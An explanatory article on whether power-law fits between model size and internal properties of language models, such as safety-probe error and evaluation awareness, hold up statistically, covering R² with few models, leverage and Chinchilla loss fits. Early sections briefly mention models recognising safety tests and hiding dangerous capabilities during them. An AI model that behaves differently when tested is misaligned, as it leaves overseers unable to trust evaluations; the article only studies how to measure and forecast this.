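# Do power-law fits between model size and internal properties of AI models hold up?

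## How a fit between model size and an internal property is made

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its size, N, is its number of parameters, the weights that training sets. Models that anyone can download range from about a hundred million parameters to more than a trillion, and many of their properties change with size. A scaling law is a formula for how one of these properties changes with N. Researchers get it by measuring the property in models of several sizes and fitting a curve to the results.

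The best-known scaling laws describe training loss, the error a model makes in predicting text. Researchers have also fitted curves of this kind to internal properties, meaning what a model stores in its weights or represents in its activations (the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text). Examples are how many facts a model has memorised and how clearly its activations distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers can't measure such a property directly, so they measure a proxy, a quantity they take to stand for it, and plot the proxy against model size, N. They then usually fit a power law, y = A·N^b, where y is the proxy and A and b are constants. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws of all kinds, 45 of which described their trends with a power law.

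### What the fit is for

One use of these fits is forecasting. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, want to predict the error of the small classifiers that companies use to monitor their models, which read the activations and flag harmful requests. Each new model needs a new classifier, and nobody knows how good it will be until someone has collected the labels and trained it. If the error follows a known curve in N, a safety team can measure it on the small models of a series and calculate it for the next one up. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, want to predict to what extent future models will recognise safety tests, because a model that recognises a test may hide dangerous capabilities during it.

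The other use of the curve is to estimate N from a measured property. Developers of the most widely used models rarely publish N, so outsiders can't tell whether a model beats its rivals because of better methods or because it is bigger. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, measures how accurately a model continues famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asks models 1,400 factual questions graded by obscurity. Both fit a curve to models with known N, then use it to find the size that matches a closed model's score. The estimates are rough, with Li's 90% prediction interval running from about a third of the estimated size to about three times it.

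### Choosing the models and counting their parameters

A model family is a set of models of several sizes that one developer releases under one name and builds in largely the same way. Wu and Wei's basic fit uses the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Staying inside one family holds much of the training regime constant, meaning the data, optimizer, later tuning and other things besides size that models can share. Mixing families gives more points and a broader claim, but it also adds differences between the models that are unrelated to size. Chaudhary and colleagues mix four families and leave out Qwen, whose scores did not rise with size, so the shape of their line depends partly on which families they included.

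Counting parameters is nearly routine for a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts model has layers split into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Such a model has two sizes: total parameters, which include every expert, and active parameters, which include only the weights used for a given token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives both. The larger model has 128 experts per block, of which the router picks four, and has 116.8 billion total parameters and 5.1 billion active ones. The smaller has 20.9 billion and 3.6 billion. The larger model is therefore 5.6 times the size of the smaller by total parameters, but 1.4 times by active parameters. With the same measurements of the proxy, a power law drawn through these two models alone would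 have an exponent nearly five times as large if size meant active parameters rather than total ones.

Whether to use total or active parameters depends on the property. For factual knowledge in mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters gave an R² of 0.67 and active parameters 0.41 (R², defined below, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow the line). That makes sense if facts are stored in experts that are idle most of the time. The argument for total parameters is weaker for a property of the activations on a single text.

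Even the active count depends on whether one includes the input embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 31.75 billion total parameters, of which 3.75 billion are active counting the input embeddings and 3.31 billion without them. This choice can change a fit a lot, especially for small models, where embeddings make up a larger share of the weights. When Li and colleagues refitted laws for training loss to an existing set of small models, leaving the embeddings out of N changed the result substantially, and the gap between the two versions widened at larger scales.

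### From an internal property to one number per model

The most common proxy in this literature comes from a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to see what each layer of a network contributes. The probe multiplies each number in h, the list of activations at one layer, by a weight, then adds the results and a constant: score = w·h + c. A researcher collects examples with and without some property, such as test prompts and ordinary prompts, and picks w so that the two groups get different scores. Chaudhary and colleagues use a simple choice of w, the average activation on test prompts minus the average on ordinary ones.

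Probes find only what someone has decided to look for, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, considers an inherent limit of the method. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how to test this by pushing the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. A fit of probe scores against N normally doesn't include this test.

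Researchers grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the probe scores the negative example higher more often than the positive one. The AUROC needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no", so it is convenient for comparing models whose scores lie on different scales.

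A model with 80 layers yields 80 probes, but each model gets only one point on the plot. Chaudhary and colleagues keep the best layer and plot the distance of its AUROC from 0.5. Wu and Wei plot the error, 1 − AUROC, averaged over three training runs of the probe. These measures can give very different slopes on a logarithmic axis. If the AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the distance from 0.5 grows by an eighth, while the error halves. Wu and Wei plot the same seven Qwen2.5 models as AUROC, where the points bend towards 1, and as error on logarithmic axes, where they lie close to a straight line.

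Nikolić compresses hundreds of accuracy scores per model with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the models. The paper treats this sum as an index of size, on the stated assumption that size is the main reason the models differ. If training duration had varied more than size, the same procedure would have produced an index of training duration.

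### Logarithms, least squares and R²

Taking the logarithm of both sides of y = A·N^b gives

log y = log A + b·log N.

If Y = log y and X = log N, this is the equation of a straight line with slope b and intercept log A. The slope b is the exponent, so doubling N multiplies y by 2^b, whatever the starting value of N.

The log-log fit chooses the line that makes the sum of squared vertical distances from the points as small as possible. With X̄ and Ȳ for the averages, Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, gives the standard solution:

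b = Σ(X − X̄)(Y − Ȳ) / Σ(X − X̄)², and log A = Ȳ − b·X̄.

The coefficient of determination compares what the line misses with how much the points varied in the first place. With Ŷ for the height of the line at each point,

R² = 1 − Σ(Y − Ŷ)² / Σ(Y − Ȳ)².

It is 1 when every point lies on the line and 0 when the line does no better than the plain average.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Five models of one family have these probe errors, and base-2 logarithms keep the numbers tidy (the base does not affect b):

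| N (billions) | log₂ N | Probe error | log₂ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | −2.32 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.17 | −2.56 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.15 | −2.74 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.13 | −2.94 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.12 | −3.06 |

The averages are X̄ = 2 and Ȳ = −2.72. The numerator of b is −1.86 and the denominator is 10, so b = −0.186. The intercept is −2.72 + 0.37 = −2.35, so A = 2^−2.35 = 0.196. Each doubling of N multiplies the error by 2^−0.186 = 0.88, a drop of 12%. The squared distances from the line add up to 0.0039, and the squared distances from the average add up to 0.350, so R² = 1 − 0.0039/0.350 = 0.99.

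Real fits look much the same. For the seven Qwen2.5 models, Wu and Wei report an error of 0.15·N^−0.22 on the task of telling true statements from false ones, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The exponent has a standard error of 0.02, and the fit has an R² of 0.94.

But taking logarithms changes how much each point counts in the fit. A miss of 0.01 counts for more at an error of 0.12 than at 0.20, because it is a larger fraction of the value, so the fit gives more weight to points with small y. Li and colleagues advise against the shortcut for this reason, while noting that it is very common. A proxy value of exactly zero has no logarithm, and Altmann observes that researchers typically drop such points.

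### Three curves and where they lead

Two other kinds of fit are closely related to the power law. A power law with a floor, y = E + A·N^−a, falls towards E but never below it. A log-linear fit, y = c + d·log N, takes the logarithm of N but not of y, so each doubling of N adds a fixed amount to y, whereas a power law multiplies y by a fixed factor. Li's calibration of factual accuracy is log-linear, as are the regressions in *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), where the logarithm of size accounts for 81% of the variance in memorised factual knowledge but only about half of the variance in linguistic competence.

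All three curves go through the invented data comfortably, and none misses a point by more than 0.006. Carried on to a model of 1,024 billion parameters, they part company:

| Curve | Error at 16 billion (data: 0.12) | Error at 1,024 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, 0.196·N^−0.186 | 0.117 | 0.054 |
| With a floor, 0.08 + 0.12·N^−0.4 | 0.120 | 0.088 |
| Log-linear, 0.194 − 0.020·log₂ N | 0.114 | −0.006 |

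Error can't be negative, so the log-linear curve must fail before the model size at which it would fall below zero. Under the plain power law, the error keeps shrinking towards zero, while the version with a floor implies that most of the possible improvement has already happened. Rising curves can fail at an upper limit. For example, the distance of an AUROC from 0.5 can't exceed 0.5, so a power law in which that distance grows with N must eventually stop holding.

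The exponent also changes with the choice of curve. For the same five points, the exponent in size is 0.19 without a floor and 0.4 with one. Zhao (2026) explains why in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Getting a straight line requires subtracting the floor, E, before taking logarithms, but E is itself an estimate, and an error in it distorts the slope. An exponent therefore means little unless the reader knows which curve was fitted.

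When researchers compare the curves on real data, the power law does not always fit best. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) fits a power law with a floor to the loss of small models, using the amount of training text instead of N. In one case the power law had a weighted R² of 0.965, but the log-linear curve had a better score on a measure that penalizes extra constants (58.5 against 71.9, where lower is better). In representative checks that left out one data size at a time, the power law's predictions were within two standard deviations for at most two of the eight sizes.

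### Four claims under one name

When a paper reports a "scaling law" for an internal property, it may be asserting any of the following:

1. Association: larger models in the sample tend to have higher (or lower) values of the proxy.
2. Form: the relation follows this particular curve, for instance a power law, better than it follows others.
3. Continuation: the same curve will hold for models larger than any in the sample.
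4. Cause: size itself changes the property, so that a bigger N with everything else unchanged would change it too.

A good log-log fit is direct evidence that model size, N, and the property are associated. Evidence that the relationship is a power law requires comparing the fit with other curves over a wide range of sizes, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short range. Altmann cites a rule of thumb of more than two orders of magnitude. Testing whether the trend continues requires predicting the property for a model left out of the fit, then checking the prediction. A causal claim requires separating the effect of N from the effects of everything else developers change when they build a bigger model, and Zhao warns that a fitted power law does not by itself identify a mechanism.

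Chaudhary and colleagues make all four claims in a few pages. They say that probe scores rise with N, that the rise follows a "clear power-law scaling", that the law allows forecasts for larger future models, and that model capacity is "a key driver" of the effect. Their evidence for all four is one scatter plot with a trend line, plus plots of the scores by layer.

A forecast from N can also succeed when the causal claim about size is false. Suppose developers always train bigger models on more data, and only the data affects the property. Forecasts from N will then keep working as long as developers continue this practice. Inferring a closed model's hidden size from the property relies on the same practice. If its developer trained it on unusually rich data, the model would look larger than it is.

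## What R² can and cannot show when there are few models

Model families rarely come in more than seven or eight sizes, so many fits between size and an internal property use only a handful of points. A high R² is weaker evidence of a relationship when there are fewer points. With two models, R² is always 1, because a straight line passes through any two points. With three or four, it is often high even when the property has nothing to do with size.

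### High values by chance

Suppose the true exponent is zero. The values of log y then differ between models only through random errors, which are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread for every model. A fitted line will still slope a little, because it follows whatever pattern the errors happen to form, and R² will be above zero. The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Distribution under null hypothesis* gives the distribution of R² in this situation. For a straight line through n points it is

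R² ~ Beta(1/2, (n − 2)/2).

A beta distribution describes a quantity that lies between 0 and 1, and its two parameters set its shape. For n unrelated points, the average R² is 1/(n − 1), which is 0.5 for three points. With three points, R² values near 0 and near 1 are also more common than values in between.

With four models, two unrelated quantities have a 5.1% chance of giving an R² above 0.9. R² is the square of the correlation coefficient, which in this case is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and R² exceeds 0.9 only when the coefficient is above 0.949 or below −0.949. The table gives the same chance for other numbers of models, and the chance that the best of 20 unrelated proxies has an R² above 0.9.

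| Models | Average R² by chance | R² above 0.9, one proxy | R² above 0.9, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 20% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 5% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.4% | 24% |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.4% | 7% |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.1% | 2% |

These figures include falling lines as well as rising ones. If a researcher predicted a rise and would have reported only a rise, the chances for one proxy are half as large.

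A cruder check, which doesn't assume a bell curve, is whether a proxy rises or falls steadily with model size. Three different values can come in six orders, and two of those rise or fall all the way, so a third of proxies unrelated to size will pass this check across three models. The share drops to 2 in 24 (8%) for four models and 2 in 120 (1.7%) for five.

### The best of many proxies

If one unrelated proxy has a chance p of reaching an R² above 0.9, the chance that at least one of k independent proxies does so is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For four models and 20 proxies, this is 1 − 0.949^20 = 0.65. A researcher who tries 20 measures and publishes the best one will therefore find an apparent law in pure noise about two times in three. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) notes that the largest chance correlation can get close to 1 as the number of candidates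 grows and the sample size stays fixed.

Two ways of counting parameters, two ways of expressing the AUROC and five candidate layers give 20 versions of a fit. Because their results overlap, the chance of a false find is lower than the table gives for 20 independent tries, but it's still well above the chance for a single proxy. Keeping the best layer of a probe, or tuning a score until R² rises, can be a search of this kind. Readers can allow for the search only if the paper reports the number of versions tried. Multiplying p by that number gives an upper limit on the chance of a false find.

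R² also depends on which data points are included in the fit. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers each of several thousand scientists had written, and concluded that the number of scientists with x papers falls roughly as 1/x². Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, repeated Lotka's log-log fits and got an R² of 0.99 for chemists and 0.98 for physicists. But Lotka had cut off the chemists at 30 papers, when the most productive had 346, and the physicists at 17, when the maximum was 48, because the counts fluctuated too much beyond those points. For the chemists, the cut removed 91% of the range, so the R² of 0.99 describes only the data Lotka kept. Similarly, if a fit leaves out a model family, as Chaudhary and colleagues did with Qwen, its R² describes only the remaining models.

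A high R² is real evidence of a trend if the researcher chooses the proxy and the models in advance. With at least five models, an R² above 0.9 would then occur by chance at most about once in 70 attempts. Wu and Wei's fit to seven Qwen2.5 models has an R² of 0.94, which unrelated data would reach about three times in 10,000. Even if that had been the best of 20 independent proxies, the chance would be below 1%. These calculations assume independent errors, and models of one family may deviate from the line together, but luck still seems an unlikely explanation for this fit.

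### A high R² for the wrong curve

A real trend can follow a different curve from the one the researcher fits. Suppose a proxy is exactly y = 0.5 + 0.1·log₁₀(N), where N is the number of parameters in billions. A log-log fit to five models between 1 and 100 billion parameters still gives a power law, y = 0.504·N^0.073, with an R² of 0.998.

| N (billions) | True value | Fitted power law | True minus fitted |
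|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.504 | −0.004 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.546 | +0.002 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.596 | +0.004 |
| 30 | 0.648 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| 100 | 0.700 | 0.705 | −0.005 |
| 10,000 (not in the fit) | 0.900 | 0.986 | −0.086 |

Within the data, the power law is off by at most 0.005. At 10,000 billion parameters, it predicts 0.99, but the true curve gives 0.90.

The last column holds the residuals, the differences between the measured values and the line. They are negative at both ends and positive in the middle, so the true relation is curved. If the power law were right, the residuals would scatter without a pattern, which is why Altmann recommends checking them for trends. This check is weak with five models, because a measurement error of 0.01 in the proxy would hide the curve, and five random residuals will sometimes form an arch by chance.

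Adding larger models one at a time and refitting is another way to spot the problem. The three smallest models in the table give an exponent of 0.079, the four smallest 0.076, and all five 0.073. A true power law would give the same exponent each time, apart from noise.

A significance test on the slope doesn't show whether a straight line is the right shape for the data. The usual test, the F-test, compares the squared errors of a fit with the slope and a fit without it (*Linear Model and Extensions*, 2024), so a tiny p-value only rules out a flat line. *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions* (2015), a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, demonstrates this with simulated data from a curve that first falls and then rises. A straight line fitted to 200 such points had an R² of 0.745. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the largest p-value was around 10⁻³⁵, although a plot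 clearly showed that the line was wrong.

The same notes show that R² depends on the range of sizes. If the straight line is correct, R² will be close to

b²·Var(X) / (b²·Var(X) + σ²),

where Var(X) is the variance of log N and σ² is the variance of the errors. Suppose the exponent is 0.1 and the proxy has random errors of about 7%. Five models spread evenly over a tenfold range of sizes then give an R² of around 0.58. Spread over a thousandfold range, they give 0.93. The law and the noise are the same in both cases, so comparing R² between two papers says little about which relation is tighter. Carnegie Mellon University also warns against comparing the R² of a fit to y with that of a fit to log y. That rules out the tempting shortcut of choosing between a log-linear fit and a power law by taking whichever has the higher R².

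### How uncertain the exponent is

Papers that report only b, R² and n still contain enough to calculate the standard error of the exponent, which is the typical size of its random error:

SE(b) = |b|·√((1/R² − 1)/(n − 2)).

The derivation uses Sxx, the sum of squared deviations of log N from its average, and Syy, the same sum for log y. The squared errors around the fitted line sum to (1 − R²)·Syy. Dividing this by n − 2 gives the error variance, since fitting the slope and intercept uses two degrees of freedom, and dividing again by Sxx gives the square of SE(b). Because R² = b²·Sxx/Syy, we can replace Syy with b²·Sxx/R², and Sxx cancels to give the formula. This agrees with The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Statistical significance test for R²*, which gives the F statistic for a straight line as R²·(n − 2)/(1 − R²). That statistic equals (b/SE(b))².

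The formula gives a standard error of 0.025 for Wu and Wei's exponent of −0.22 (R² = 0.94, n = 7), close to the 0.02 they report.

A 95% confidence interval extends some multiple of the standard error to either side of b. In large samples the multiple is about 2, but it is 2.6 for seven models, 4.3 for four and 12.7 for three, because so few points also give a poor estimate of the error variance. Take an exponent of 0.20 and an R² of 0.9:

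| Models | 95% interval for an exponent of 0.20 |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.65 to 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| 7 | 0.12 to 0.28 |

Three models are too few to tell whether the line rises or falls. Seven are enough for that, but a forecast for a model 100 times larger is still imprecise, because the proxy could grow less than twofold or more than threefold.

A forecast for one new model needs a prediction interval, which adds the new model's own random error to the uncertainty of the line. If X₀ is the logarithm of the new model's size and s is the standard deviation of the errors, the standard error of the forecast is

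s·√(1 + 1/n + (X₀ − X̄)²/Sxx).

The last term grows with the forecast's distance from the average size of the fitted models, so the interval widens too. But the interval accounts only for random error around the chosen curve. For the log-linear proxy in the example above, the 95% prediction interval at 10,000 billion runs from 0.94 to 1.04, which excludes the true value of 0.90.

### Leverage and leaving models out

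One very large or very small model can determine the slope almost alone. A point's leverage says how far the line moves with it. For model i it is

h = 1/n + (Xᵢ − X̄)²/Sxx.

If a model's leverage h is 0.9 and its log y rises by 1, the fitted line at that model's size rises by 0.9. The leverages in a straight-line fit add up to 2, so with five models the average is 0.4.

In a hypothetical example, four models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters have proxy values of 0.20, 0.22, 0.19 and 0.21, and a fifth with 1,024 billion has a value of 0.40. The log-log fit has an exponent of 0.10 and an R² of 0.89. The largest model has a leverage of 0.94, so the line passes close to it whatever its value, and its residual would be small even if the model were unusual. Without that model, both the exponent and R² drop to zero, because the four small models show no trend. The fit therefore compares one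 large model with a cluster of small ones, and anything unusual about the large one that raised its value to 0.40 would produce the same line.

A leave-one-out refit exposes this by removing each model in turn and fitting the line again. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) used this check in a study of small AI agents that repeat their mistakes. These agents act by writing calls to other software. When a call fails, the program that runs the agent normally adds the failed call and the error message to the text the model reads next. Gumaan tested whether this makes the model less likely to write the same call again. The score, corrective gain, is the log-probability of the failed call before the failure minus its log-probability afterwards. A negative value means the record of the failure made a repeat more likely.

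The gain was negative for all six models, which came from four families and had between 0.135 and 1.7 billion parameters. It was −23.9 nats (natural-log units) for the smallest and −13.9 nats for the largest. A log-linear fit had a slope of 9.5 nats per tenfold increase in size and an R² of 0.64. The fitted line reached zero at 37.6 billion parameters, which one could read as the size at which agents stop being drawn towards the failed call.

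When Gumaan left out one model at a time, the size at which the line crosses zero moved between 20 and 79 billion. The gains listed in the paper show that it drops to about 20 billion without the largest model and rises to about 79 billion without the smallest, when R² also falls to about a third. Gumaan gives the 37.6 billion figure only "in order to argue against it", because it is more than 20 times the size of the largest model tested.

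Even the range from 20 to 79 billion understates the uncertainty. By the formula above, the slope of 9.5 has a standard error of 3.6, and its 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 19.4. That interval includes a slope of 0, which would give a flat line that never reaches zero.

Gumaan relies instead on comparisons within families, where the training data are roughly the same. The three SmolLM2 models lie close to a line, with an R² of 0.97. But three unrelated points would fit a line that well about one time in ten, whereas six unrelated points would reach an R² of 0.64 only about one time in 18, so the higher R² is, on its own, weaker evidence of a trend. A second task, program repair, gives the within-family result some further support, since the larger of two SmolLM2 models again had the milder gain.

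### More points do not settle the form

Researchers also fit power laws to data on cities, which are plentiful. Many quantities, such as economic output or the number of patents, seem to follow a power law in a city's population, and researchers have usually argued for these laws with a log-log fit and a high R². In *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016) re-examined 15 datasets, most of them covering hundreds of cities. They point out that an R² near 1 doesn't show whether the law could plausibly have produced the data.

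To find out, they wrote five versions of the power law, each with a different assumption about how cities scatter around the curve, and tested whether the data looked typical of what each version would produce. The version behind the ordinary log-log fit assumes the same spread in log y at every size. It passed on two of the 15 datasets, income and railway stations in the United Kingdom. All five versions failed on 12 of the 15. These failures undermine the confidence intervals, which are valid only if the assumed version is true. The power law itself might still hold with some other kind of scatter.

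The assumption about scatter can also change the exponent. For cinema attendance in European cities, the ordinary fit gives an exponent of 1.46, so a city ten times as large would sell about 29 times as many tickets. Leitão and colleagues described the data better by letting the spread in log y vary with city size. The exponent then fell to 1.00, which means that attendance grows in proportion to population.

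Altmann finds similar disagreement in a related law, which says that a city's population falls as a power of its rank in the list of largest cities. Every straight-line fit to the data for Australia, Brazil and the United Kingdom had an R² above 0.99. For Brazil, these fits gave an exponent of 0.91, with a standard error of 0.001. Maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable, gave between 1.00 and 1.19, depending on how the calculation is set up. Changing the method therefore moved the exponent by at least 90 standard errors. The R² is high partly because the cities are sorted from largest to smallest, so population falls with rank whatever law the cities follow.

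Much of the disagreement between methods comes from the small cities. A log-log fit gives a small town the same weight as a capital, so the smaller half of Brazil's municipalities supply half of the points, though they hold only 8% of its people. In the British railway data, Altmann shows that the log-log line fits the small cities well but badly underestimates the number of stations in London. This is the reverse of the leverage problem, where one distant point among five controls the line. Fits that pool dozens of AI models can have the same problem if most of the models are small, because the small models then largely determine the exponent that people want to use to make forecasts about the largest ones.

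## Training loss: fits that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

Researchers have studied how training loss scales more than they have studied the scaling of any internal property, and they use methods from that work to fit internal properties. They can train dozens or hundreds of models to fit loss, so having too few data points is less of a problem. But curves that fit the same runs about equally well can still predict very different losses for larger models.

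### Two rules for spending a training budget

Training a language model takes roughly C = 6·N·D arithmetic operations (FLOPs), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A developer with a fixed compute budget can therefore train a big model on little text or a small model on a lot. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) fitted power laws to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and advised putting most extra compute into size, with the best N growing as C^0.73. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that N and D should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as C^0.5. With 100 times the compute, Kaplan's fit gives a model 29 times as large trained on 3.5 times as much text, while Hoffmann's gives ten times as much of both.

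Much of the gap comes from how the two groups counted parameters. Kaplan left the embeddings out of N, which matters most for small models. Pearce and Song (*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, 2024) generated artificial losses from Hoffmann's law for 20 model sizes between 790 parameters and 1.58 billion. When they left out the embeddings, as Kaplan had, the fitted exponent was close to 0.73. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, 2026) reproduced the discrepancy in the same way using real models with only two layers. Other work, reviewed in a survey by Li and colleagues, also attributes the gap to differences in the learning-rate schedule and other training settings.

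### Fitting the five constants

Hoffmann's law, known as the Chinchilla law after a model from the same study, is

L = E + A·N^−a + B·D^−b.

The floor E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and text. The second term is the extra loss from limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. For a given budget C, substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives a·A·N^−a = b·B·D^−b. The best N therefore grows as C^(b/(a+b)), so an error in a or b changes the recommended N. Hoffmann's exponents, a ≈ 0.34 and b ≈ 0.28, give C^0.45.

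No formula gives the best constants directly, because taking logarithms doesn't turn this sum into a straight line. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Take a trial set of constants and, for every run, calculate the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and the measured loss.
2. Combine the differences into one fitting error with the Huber function, which squares small differences but grows only linearly for large ones, so that one odd run has less influence.
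3. Adjust the constants until the fitting error stops falling, and repeat this from 4,500 different starting points.
4. Keep the constants with the lowest fitting error.

Each search can stop in a local minimum, so the best result among them isn't necessarily the best possible fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei recount that Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data in Hoffmann's paper from a published graph and found that the paper's reported constants fit them poorly. The optimizer had also stopped too early when calculating the confidence intervals, which came out implausibly narrow.

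Many researchers prefer another of Hoffmann's methods, which doesn't require fitting five constants. They train models of several sizes with the same compute budget, fit a parabola to the losses and take its lowest point as the best size. The true curve isn't a parabola, however, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method is systematically biased. The paper traces the resulting forecast errors to the choice of model sizes at each budget.

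### Equally good fits, different forecasts

Mlodozeniec and Frei asked how much the forecast depends on which of several good fits the procedure returns. They used four published sets of 81 to 149 training runs each. Two sets, Hoffmann's and the one for Meta's Llama 3, came from digitized graphs. The third came from Apple, and the fourth was Delphi, a suite of models from the open research project Marin.

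For each set of runs, they ran the standard procedure with 3,125 starting points, close to Hoffmann's number, and noted the fitting error. They then searched for other constants that fit the same runs at least as well. From these they picked the two fits with the highest and lowest predicted loss at 300 times the largest training compute, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed between the two curves by a factor of 14 in the most consistent of the four sets and 146 in the least consistent. Their search could have missed more extreme fits, so the true ranges may be wider.

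Poor optimization accounts for part of this spread. The standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum, so there can be many other fits that are just as good. Using more starting points generally narrowed the spread. Mlodozeniec and Frei couldn't calculate how much of the spread would remain with perfect optimization, because that would have taken too much compute for a law with five constants.

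Fits of a law with three constants, E + A·C^−a, can agree on the data and disagree beyond it. In an artificial example, ten points were drawn, with 2% random noise, from a curve whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 partway through the data. Two fits had errors that differed by less than 0.12%. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, their forecasts of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

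To show that both fits were nearly optimal, Mlodozeniec and Frei divided the space of possible constants into boxes. They rewrote the law so that raising any constant raises every predicted loss in the data, so a box's lowest and highest predictions are at two opposite corners. Those predictions give a lower limit on the fitting error in each box. The algorithm discards boxes that can't contain a better fit than the best so far, and splits the others until the gap between the best fit's error and the lowest remaining limit is negligible. Unlike the standard search, this method proves how close the result is to the optimum.

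The same method gives the range of forecasts from all fits within 1% of the optimum. At 300 times the largest compute, the forecasts range from 0.12 to 0.24, but the curve that generated the data has a loss of about 0.045, below all of them. The near-optimal fits all flatten out towards a floor that the true curve doesn't have. Mlodozeniec and Frei deliberately designed the curve so that several fits would suit it, but the example still illustrates that a complete list of good fits covers only one form of law, which may be the wrong one.

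Small differences in loss also correspond to large differences in compute, so a forecast can be close on loss and still be far off on the compute needed to reach it. With Hoffmann's exponents, the part of the loss above the floor falls only as about C^−0.15 when N and D grow at their best rates. Lowering that part by a tenth takes twice the compute, and halving it takes about 90 times as much.

### R² and the choice of law

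Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, compared different forms of law on the same runs. The Chinchilla law adds the effects of size and text separately, so the benefit of extra parameters is the same however much text the model sees. They propose a law with one more constant, k, that lets the two interact:

L = (A·N^−a + B·D^−b)^k + E.

When k = 1, this law is the Chinchilla law. They trained a grid of 134 configurations with up to 4.9 billion parameters and fitted both laws, along with a more complex one called Farseer, to most of the grid. They then used the fits to forecast the loss of three larger runs with up to 10.8 billion parameters.

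| Law | R² inside the grid | Average error inside the grid | Average error on the three larger runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skaling | 0.998 | 0.33% | 0.70% |
| Chinchilla | 0.992 | 0.81% | 5.17% |
| Farseer | 0.967 | 1.66% | 3.98% |

Fits with R² values of 0.992 and 0.998 would look equally convincing in a paper, but their forecast errors differ sevenfold. Farseer has the lowest R² of the three laws but still forecasts better than the Chinchilla law. This ranking is tentative because it rests on only three larger runs. On an older and larger set of runs, the Skaling and Chinchilla laws had almost the same error on the furthest runs, 2.31% and 2.46%. But at the compute budgets of the largest current models, these two laws recommend ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of 100.

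A law can also forecast loss well when its constants are wrong. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of fitting scaling laws, found that the Chinchilla law can match the measured losses without recovering the constants that produced them. The Chinchilla law still predicted loss more accurately than a Kaplan-style power law throughout the tests. The simpler Kaplan-style law was more robust for predicting the best model size, and the Chinchilla method failed on a set of image-and-text models.

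### When tokens are a fixed multiple of parameters

Hoffmann's study is the source of a widely used rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Many researchers now train all the models for a scaling study at one such ratio, k, so that D = kN. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show why this makes it nearly impossible to separate the effect of size from that of text. Substituting D = kN into the Chinchilla law gives

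L = E + A·N^−a + B·k^−b·N^−b.

If the two exponents are equal, the terms merge:

L = E + (A + B·k^−a)·N^−a.

The runs then determine only the sum A + B·k^−a, so any A and B that give the same sum fit equally well. Suppose a = b = 0.3, every model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and N and D are in billions. The three laws below give the same loss at every size in the data. The last two columns show the loss above the floor for a model with 1 billion parameters.

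| What lowers the loss | A | B | 20 tokens per parameter | 200 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Text only | 0 | 1.47 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Measurements at 20 tokens per parameter cannot show which of the three laws is right. All three give the same forecast for a larger model at that ratio, so the choice between them matters only when someone changes the ratio or wants to know how much model size itself affects the loss.

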